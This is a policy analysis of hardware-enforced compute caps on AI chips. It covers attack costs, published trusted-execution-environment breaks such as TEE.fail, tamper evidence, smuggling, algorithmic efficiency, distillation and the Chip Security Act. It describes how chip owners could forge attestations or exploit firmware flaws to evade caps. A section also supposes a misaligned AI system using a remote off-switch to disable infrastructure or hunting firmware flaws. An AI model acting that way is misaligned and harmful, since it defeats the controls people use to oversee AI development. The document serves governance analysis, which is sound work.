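Suppose that altering a chip takes a day and costs $10,000. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the proposals.) Altering 32,768 chips would then cost about $330 million, a third of their purchase price, and take 11 months even with 100 sets of equipment, which would be a serious obstacle. But if each chip took an hour and cost $1,000, the work would take two weeks with the same equipment and cost about $33 million, a small expense for a state.

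### Failures that open one chip and failures that open all

An attack matters far more if it works on every chip of a design.

| Failure | What the attacker gains | How many chips it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in firmware or design | A way to skip the licence check or falsify a meter | Every chip with the flaw |
| Secrets leaking through power use or radio signals | A chip's secret key, without opening the chip | One at a time, unless chips share the secret |
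| Extraction of a key by physical attack | The ability to sign false reports in a chip's name | One at a time, unless chips share the key |
| Compromised manufacture | A hidden way round the mechanism | Possibly a whole production run |
| Theft of the authority's signing key | The ability to issue valid licences | Every chip that accepts the key |

Among failures that affect many chips, flaws in firmware and design are the most likely. SGX, an older trusted execution environment from Intel, had a long series of them, and the survey lists attacks such as Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. A manufacturer can often fix firmware, but an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install the fix.

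O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that a flaw in one would free only a fraction of all chips. This helps less against large owners. If an owner had 100,000 chips divided equally among four designs, a flaw in one design would free 25,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days at the effective rate used earlier.

A chip's owner can use its stolen key to make another device sign reports in that chip's name. The owner could load the key into a second chip at a permitted location and move the original elsewhere. A verifier with a complete register can reject duplicate identities, so each stolen key hides only one chip. Designers lose this limit if they give many chips the same secret.

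The survey identifies compromised manufacture as the main threat from states, because one secret change to the design, the factory's process or the packaging can put the same backdoor in thousands of chips. A state could also divert some parts before anyone adds the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne say that building this processor into the main chip would make diversion harder. This wouldn't help against a backdoor in the design itself, which outsiders could find only by comparing finished chips with a design they had checked.

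A thief with the authority's signing key could license any number of chips without touching them. If the matching public key is permanently wired into the chips, the authority can't replace it. Dividing signing power among several parties would force the thief to steal more than one key. Inspectors might also notice a theft if an owner's chips kept working after the owner stopped requesting licences.

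### The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in server processors. Intel says two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose the keys that sign SGX attestations. According to The Hacker News (2025), the third, TEE.fail, came weeks later and works on newer Intel and AMD servers.

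The encryption of the server's main memory failed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that these processors encrypt the same data in the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. Intel's earlier version for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with up to 1 TB for the server version.

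The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an owner has both. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. Estimates of attack costs can therefore become badly outdated within a few years.

With this equipment, the team extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had all its security updates. They could then sign reports that a program was running in a protected environment when it wasn't. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running GPU workloads without any protection.

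The team did this by breaking the server's half of the arrangement, which is supposed to establish which machine the GPU belongs to and what software controls it. They did not need to extract a key from Nvidia's chip. Gu and colleagues had pointed out that combining the two halves gives attackers more places to attack, because the protected machine on the main processor has full power to configure the GPU.

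When the owner controls the server, a compute cap can still rely on an attestation that a chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware, but not on one that a particular program ran on that machine. A developer could run a forbidden training program and present an attestation for a permitted one. A program that checks a training transcript and answers yes or no would have the same problem if it ran on the developer's own machines. On a neutral cluster that both sides guard, neither side could easily attach the equipment needed for this attack.

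The TEE.fail attack works on one server at a time, but the equipment is reusable. Assuming a technician needs a day per server, 20 technicians could extract the keys of all 4,096 eight-GPU servers in the earlier example in about seven months. A register of genuine servers wouldn't stop this, because the stolen keys would all belong to registered servers.

Some services also made a single break far more damaging. Secret, a blockchain system for private contracts, relied on one master key that all its validating machines shared. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attack on one machine could obtain that key. Like a compute cap, such systems are meant to let strangers trust a machine without trusting its operator, and TEE.fail shows that an operator with physical access can defeat that protection.

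The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. This position is defensible for a cloud service, whose customers rely on the company to guard its building, but a compute cap is meant to restrain the company that guards the building.

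AMD released updates for another flaw that required physical access to exploit, even though *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that attack outside the company's threat model. Firmware could fix that flaw, but according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. The weakness in that encryption will therefore remain until the servers are replaced.

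Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. A regulator could do the same with sites under inspection. Proof of location would not help if the server were in the suspect's own unguarded building.

Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud operator could read the memory of protected machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. The researchers reported that it worked every time without anyone touching the hardware. Such an attack is worse for a cap than TEE.fail because an owner could automate it across thousands of servers.

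According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, but the next generation of GPUs does. This is an improvement, but TEE.fail succeeded against memory that was already encrypted. Research on attestation for AI also still assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large models, excludes spying on memory connections and swapping GPUs from its threat model. A regulator using it for a cap would need guards, seals or inspectors to make that assumption true.

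### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to tamper with it, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has. No AI chip is close to tamper-proof against a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tampering should cost companies and private groups more than complying would, but that tampering by states only has to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections.

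Large training runs need many chips, which helps inspectors find that evidence. To reach 10^26 FLOP in six months at the earlier effective rate, a cheating owner would need about 16,000 altered chips. If the owner had 32,768 chips in total, a random sample of five would have a 96 per cent chance of including an altered one. If the owner had a million, inspectors would need to sample about 190 for a similar chance. Cutting open 190 chips worth $30,000 each would cost $5.7 million, which is little compared with the cost of the training run.

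These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, they would need to examine about 380 of the million. The survey cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level includes destructive tests of sampled hardware, but its designers didn't think that level was feasible yet. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

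Timing is a bigger weakness, because an 88-day training run could start and finish between two half-yearly inspections. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that frequently send a signed "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that went silent. This would shorten the delay, but inspectors would still have to get into the building.

Tamper evidence also cannot stop an owner who openly breaks the seals, expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden run. A cap that has to work in that situation needs a housing that disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

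The best commercial examples of such housings are encouraging but small. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. The manufacturers of the four devices publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. The devices protect secret keys, and adapting their housings to AI chips would require a way to remove far more heat.

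For an agreement between states, tamper evidence is the more realistic standard, but it makes the cap depend on what the other states do when they find a broken seal. If they take six months to agree on a response, the forbidden training run will already have finished.

### The copy-protection objection

Rohlf compares hardware controls on chips to the digital locks on films and games, where the user has the device and the seller tries to limit what the user can do with it. He concludes that the controls would have to be nearly perfect, because a state would look for flaws in the firmware, try to steal the source code and target the engineers who wrote it.

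Physical attacks on chips spread less easily than film piracy, because altering one chip unlocks only that chip, while anyone can copy an unlocked film. Attacks on a firmware flaw don't have this limit, because the program that exploits the flaw is as easy to copy as a film. A trained model is easy to copy too, so one successful evasion could make a forbidden model available to everyone.

Rohlf's own test is whether the cost of an attack grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. He suggests that it might if an attacker needed special equipment to extract a different key from every chip. Supporters of hardware caps want the same thing, so much of the disagreement is about whether designers can avoid flaws shared across chips.

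CNAS pointed to the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has largely withstood attacks in recent years, though Rohlf expects attackers to try much harder to break a chip control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing chips often would help, since each new generation could remove known flaws and force attackers to start again. But an owner could keep using the old chips, so a flaw found in the first year could remain useful for several more.

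On present evidence, Rohlf's objection is strong against a licence check in firmware. It is weaker against a design that combines a separate key for each chip, a sealed housing and regular inspections, but nobody has built that combination for AI chips and asked skilled attackers to break it.

### The off-switch as a target

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even if an agency never misused a mechanism that can stop AI chips, the mechanism would attract attackers who wanted to disrupt legitimate work. One break-in might affect every company's data centres, which an attacker would otherwise have to disable company by company.

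An attacker could shut down licensed chips without the signing keys by keeping the licensing service offline, because the chips stop when their licences aren't renewed. If every chip had a one-week licence and the renewal dates were evenly spread, half the chips would stop within three and a half days. If chips also had to prove their location, an attacker could instead flood the servers that time the chips' replies. Couriers could carry emergency licences to a few hospitals, but could hardly reach every chip owner during an attack.

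The power to update the rules is even more dangerous. An attacker who could sign firmware for guarantee processors could make them all block every job immediately. Requiring signatures from several states would make this much harder. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that redundancy inside the device can also add risk, because with several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the chip.

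The public has distrusted such functions before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which was designed to let government agencies listen to calls when they had legal authority. O'Gara and colleagues report that it never came into wide use, because of privacy objections and technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks.

### AI systems as attackers

Sastry and colleagues raised the possibility that a misaligned AI system could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, covers hacking, and its highest level is Critical. A general hacking rating can't show that a model can defeat an AI chip's security. But as models get better at hacking, it becomes less safe to assume that finding a flaw in protected firmware will take scarce experts many months.

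An AI system would probably threaten the mechanisms' software first. A chip owner could have thousands of copies of the system search the firmware for a flaw, and finding one would compromise every chip running that version. The system could also act on its own, and if a developer used it to manage a cluster, it might already have access to the programs that load licences and collect meter readings.

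AI systems are less of a threat to the physical protections, because they need people or machines to cut open a housing or replace a processor. They could still help a less skilled group plan the work. This favours designs that put the cap in a separate sealed processor and keep its software short. O'Gara and colleagues recommend proving mathematically that the most critical components behave correctly under attack, but expect that doing this for every component would be infeasible.

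Defenders can use the same AI systems to look for flaws before the chips leave the factory, when a repair is cheap and doesn't need the owner's consent. After that, the advantage shifts to the owner, who can refuse updates and keep testing the old firmware with every new AI model.

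## Reaching dangerous capabilities outside the cap

A government might be able to train a forbidden model without breaking into its chips, either by using chips that lack the mechanism or by reaching the same capability with less computation than the cap allows. Enough uncapped chips already exist for hundreds of simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. On mid-range estimates of progress in training methods, a cap fixed at 10^26 FLOP would also lose most of its effect within about three years. The case for a cap is stronger for capabilities that nobody has reached yet.

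### Chips already sold and smuggled

No AI chip on the market enforces a compute cap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents, each with the rated computing power of one H100, to roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That implies a total of about 22 million. In a separate study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to add another 23 million in 2026. The 90-day run to 10^26 FLOP described earlier used 32,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of the combined 45 million.

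Many of these chips belong to large companies in countries that could regulate them directly. Smuggled chips are harder to regulate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both rely heavily on guesses about undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) had estimated that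 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

For a compute cap, the size of each shipment matters as much as the total shipped. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. At the H100's effective rate, 56 chips would take about 140 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Even the 2,000-chip order that one dealer described to the New York Times would take four years.

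A few alleged schemes are much larger. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four of the 90-day runs at once. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, and the charges are unproven.

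A smuggled chip with a built-in licence check would still need licences, but smuggling weakens any scheme that depends on a complete register of owners. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The difference shows that a manufacturer can lose track of enough chips for a frontier run, though it doesn't prove that the rest went to China.

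### Chips from other makers

A cap that only American chipmakers install would leave out Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Estimates of its output vary widely. A US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 that year. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that US officials had used an estimate of "a few million" for 2026.

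These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations also puts the share at 4 per cent, using production assumptions it considers very aggressive. Feith (2026), testifying before the US Senate, cited an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that the share is 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

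Such percentages matter for a race between countries, but whether a cap works depends on the absolute amount of computing power. At the effective rate used for the H100, 880,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. If only a tenth of that computing power were usable for training, the run would take 33 days.

The figure on paper probably overstates how much training compute Huawei can supply. About half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory and are meant for processing prompts. Huawei's software is also immature, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Production is also limited by the supply of fast memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, and thinks Chinese-made memory alone would support about a million H100-equivalents a year by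 2028. These obstacles would keep Huawei well behind Nvidia, but a state that prioritized one forbidden run could probably still find enough chips for it. A cap can therefore bind China only if China agrees to put the mechanism in its own chips.

Consumer chips are less useful for evading the cap on very large training runs. If a gaming card did an eighth of an H100's work, a developer would need 256,000 cards to replace 32,000 H100s, and would have to train over slow links with little memory on each card. The cards are much more useful for running and adapting finished models. Gomes notes that free tools already let people run compressed versions of open models on ordinary computers.

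### Doing more with the same computation

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the computation needed for a given capability falls over time. Estimates of how fast it falls differ enormously.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computation needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They used more than 200 evaluations of models from that period, and their data covered only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training.

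Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then separated the effect of computation from the effect of better methods with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(computation) + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This result is very sensitive to k, and the data from the three families are consistent with anything from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction each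 year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, measured how quickly later developers match an existing capability. For each of several scores on a general index, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with the least computation. Across these lines, the computation needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

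The table applies the main estimates to a cap fixed at 10^26 FLOP. (This is the author's arithmetic and comes from none of the studies. It assumes that the trend stays constant for three years.)

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Older run that 10^26 FLOP can match after three years | Computation that matches the original 10^26 FLOP run | H100s needed to do this in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
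| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 150 |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10^29 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1, for only 13 days |

The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that one chip could soon do in two weeks what 32,000 chips recently did in three months. Epoch AI shows how such estimates can go wrong in a newsletter that reviews these studies. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. If that gap were a monthly trend, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

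Even if the threefold estimate is right, a fixed cap would be much weaker in three years. Epoch AI has found that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year's usual progress for leading models. A cap set between the amounts of computation used in the two runs would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

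### Progress when nobody can scale up

These trends come from a period when the largest runs kept growing. If every developer had to stay under a cap, training methods might improve more slowly.

Some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the modern transformer needed about a sixth as much computation as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and a 26th as much at 3 × 10^16. The switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 scales, on a logarithmic measure. Part of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that saves more computation as runs grow, and a cap would stop that growth. The evidence is limited, because the experiments stopped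 at 10^18 FLOP and the study extrapolated to 10^23.

Researchers may also need large runs to find out which ideas work. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the most important past advances took large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A strict cap could slow similar discoveries too.

Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much a cap could slow progress. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale from more computation and better methods together. With computation held fixed, better methods alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year, so a year's progress would have taken almost two years. The estimate for fixed computation ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same progress could have taken from 13 months to five and a half years.

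### Starting from a stronger model

The fastest estimates, such as MIRI's, are for developers who are catching up. Unlike the first developer, these developers can learn from a stronger model that already exists.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation, according to Epoch AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use distillation to avoid a legal threshold, by training a teacher above the threshold without releasing it and then selling a student that falls below the threshold.

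Distillation, in which a model is trained on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, is a much bigger problem for a cap that binds only some countries than for one that covers everyone. A universal cap would stop the developer from training the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce capabilities that somebody already has, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer go beyond the best existing models with the same amount of compute. If the cap covered only some countries, a capped developer could send millions of questions to a foreign company's more powerful model and train on the answers, which even a guarantee processor would treat as ordinary data. Anthropic says that such "distillation attacks", together with evasion of export controls, have let Chinese developers stay close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with those developers, which is a reason for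 some caution about its account, but the method is well established.

Further training takes even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For a 10^26 FLOP model, that is at most 10^24 FLOP, or a month's work for 1,000 H100s. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 were enough to remove a model's safeguards. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly all AI research.

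A developer could also train a model to just below the cap, add parameters, and continue training. This would evade a compute count that restarts with each run, but not a record that stays attached to the weights. Open models already available for download have no such record.

### More computation at the time of use

A cap on training does not limit how much computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can also ask for many answers and keep the best. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training computation.

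Suppose, for illustration, that a model of 400 billion parameters has a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a program on each attempt, and that the operator can test automatically whether the flaw is real. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, at the usual two FLOP per parameter per token, all 60 take 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 would take about 20 minutes to do this at the effective rate used earlier.

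Making many attempts works for hacking because a computer can check each result quickly. It helps less with a biological weapon, because somebody would have to test each design in a laboratory. It also can't help when the model has almost no chance of success. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, the operator would need about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

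### Lowering the cap

Regulators could lower the cap as training methods improve. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year keeps the same capability out of reach. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same schedule leaves the cap eight times too high after three years. Regulators would have to test current models regularly to learn how fast efficiency was improving.

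A lower cap affects many more people. A cap of 10^26 FLOP affects a few companies with tens of thousands of chips. After three years at the sixfold rate, the equivalent cap would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 150 H100s can reach in 90 days. That is below the 10^24 FLOP ban in the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed. After three years at the 16-fold rate, the cap would have to restrict a single server. Each reduction would mean inspecting more owners and approving more harmless projects, and it would give more people a reason to evade the cap.

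Political pressure may also push thresholds up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because ordinary frontier models have grown past the lower figure. A regulator has to decide whether its threshold should track the largest current training runs, which means raising it, or a fixed level of danger, which means lowering it. The survey also notes that updates tend to lag behind technical progress because the legal process is slow.

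### What a delay is worth

A cap that only delays a capability may still be worth having. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models the spread of AI capabilities as a contest between falling costs and enforcement. Each actor weighs what a capability is worth to it against what it would cost. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability, better hardware, better methods and spreading knowledge make it cheaper to copy. More actors then find it worth acquiring, until policing them all may cost more than the authorities can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

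In Sytsma's framework, measures that raise the cost provide only a temporary delay. For illustration, suppose that a run costs $520 million today and that a criminal group would pay $20 million for the result (these figures aren't from the RAND report). The group could afford the run after three years if the cost falls threefold a year, and in under two if it falls sixfold.

A control that triples the cost, as a limit on links might, delays the group by one year if the cost falls threefold each year. The delay is seven months if the cost falls sixfold each year, and only four and a half months at the 20-fold rate MIRI expects. A control that raises the cost tenfold would cause delays of 25, 15 and nine months at the same three rates. Even a very strong control on cost would therefore delay an actor near the margin by about two years at most.

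Sytsma argues that authorities can extend this period by choosing enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. A cap inside the chip partly fits that description, because a licence check costs about the same per chip however many chips there are. Inspections don't fit it, because each new site needs a visit.

Sytsma recommends using the time to control or fix whatever would let someone turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that could mean controlling the laboratory materials a user would still need after getting instructions from a model. For cyberattacks, defenders could use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws. A year is worth much less without this work.

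### Which dangers a training cap suits

A training cap is best suited to dangers that appear first in the largest general-purpose models and that matter as soon as they appear anywhere. A system able to take over most AI research, or to resist its developers' control, might be such a danger. Few organisations could attempt the training run, nobody would have a stronger model to distil, and a delay would give researchers time to work on safety before the capability existed. It is uncertain whether such capabilities will appear first in the largest models. GPT-5 is evidence against it, but Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5, in which case even the approach that used less compute depended on a large run.

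The same cap does little to limit specialised models. In 90 days, 32 H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP, the Biden order's reporting threshold for biological models. The cap also does not affect the misuse of models that anyone can already download, or many copies of a permitted model working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Puri's warning that models far below current thresholds can pose significant risks, and that a cap low enough to stop them would disrupt many legitimate academic and business projects.

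## Getting the mechanisms into enough chips

Uncapped chips will stay in use for years after a chipmaker starts selling capped ones. Developing the mechanisms and then replacing older chips would probably take five and a half to eight years. Lawmakers and Nvidia have moved faster on a simpler function, checking where a chip is, but location checks don't limit what the chip computes.

### What is ready and what a treaty needs

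*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility survey by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, gives the fullest account of how ready each mechanism is. Ansari reviewed the proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and merged those that overlapped, which left 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism on four levels, condensed from the nine-step scale that engineers use for the maturity of a technology, and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed.

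| Level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registers, limits on cluster size outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
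| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Multiparty approval, limits on links inside the chip |

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism suits four settings: regulation within one country, a deal between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary industry rules. A single country can do a lot with existing mechanisms because it can order its cloud companies to report and to refuse customers. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the other side's companies. Ansari's core list for a treaty has six items: inspection, control of the supply chain, and four that still require R&D (metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches).

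Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on published work and without asking a panel of engineers, and acknowledges that secret work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. At least one detail, on confidential computing across several GPUs, was out of date when the survey appeared. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on fine judgements, because nobody has publicly shown a working chip with any of the four missing mechanisms.

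### Old chips stay dangerous

Ansari bases the timeline on the 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that the new chips would take about another four years to spread widely enough. If development began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

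Ansari compares these dates with the period in which a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced chips. During that period, governments can require a mechanism by dealing with very few factories. The survey puts the end of this period at around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. Both of these end dates are rough guesses, but they leave little or no spare time, and in the pessimistic scenario even the fastest schedule finishes too late to be of much use.

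A compute cap also needs a stricter standard than "widely enough". Suppose that the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every year, roughly as Epoch AI's figures imply for 2026, and that every new chip carries the mechanism from the start of 2029. (This arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from the sources.) The 45 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 would have grown to 180 million by then, all uncapped. Four years later, those chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total, but they could still support more than 5,000 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. Even if their owners had scrapped 99 per cent of them, the rest could support 56 such runs at once.

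Companies retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Petrie and Aarne expected a chip to stay useful at the frontier for three or four years. But a fixed cap doesn't rise as chips improve. An H100 that is uncompetitive in 2033 will still perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 32,000 of them will still reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Coverage should therefore be judged by whether anybody can gather enough chips without the mechanism for one run, not by the share of all chips that carry it.

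Firmware updates and add-on devices could cover old chips sooner but would be less secure. Both need the owner's cooperation, and someone has to find the chips first.

### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification is the first of these functions to reach both a bill in Congress and a product. It needs little new hardware. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

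maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2). That rules out mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km from Singapore. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A device next to the server can't answer on the chip's behalf unless somebody has extracted the chip's key. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one, and the chip is in the area where all the circles overlap.

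The method is much better at showing which region a chip is in than which side of a border it is on. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within one millisecond to show that a chip there hadn't crossed the border. Ordinary network equipment can use up much of that time. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because network congestion can also delay replies, so a regulator would have to decide how many slow replies justify a visit.

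*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Brass and Aarne estimated several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. This is very cheap compared with the other mechanisms. They also thought the H100's existing security features could support the system.

Location checks also don't cap compute. They can confirm that a chip is in Texas or Kuala Lumpur, but not what job it is running, so a forbidden run in a permitted building would pass every check. A Chinese company could leave the chips where they are and rent them over the internet. Location checks do help keep a register of chips accurate, and every stronger scheme needs such a register. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", under which a chip that can't prove its location stops working. That would turn the check into an off-switch,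 with all the problems of an expiring licence.

### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification in the AI chips the bill covers. Such a short deadline makes sense only for a function that existing chips can nearly perform. The requirement applies before a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place.

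The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July of that year, listed several ways to comply. An exporter could use timed replies, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip. This probably made the bill easier to pass, but it also means that its passage would be weak evidence of how many chips will end up with a built-in mechanism.

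The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that a House committee approved a substitute text of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so the account rests on his recollection alone, and he wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible,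 because Nvidia was already selling the necessary components. The association may have been concerned about reliability instead, since a check that works in a demonstration can still fail too often across millions of chips in other people's buildings.

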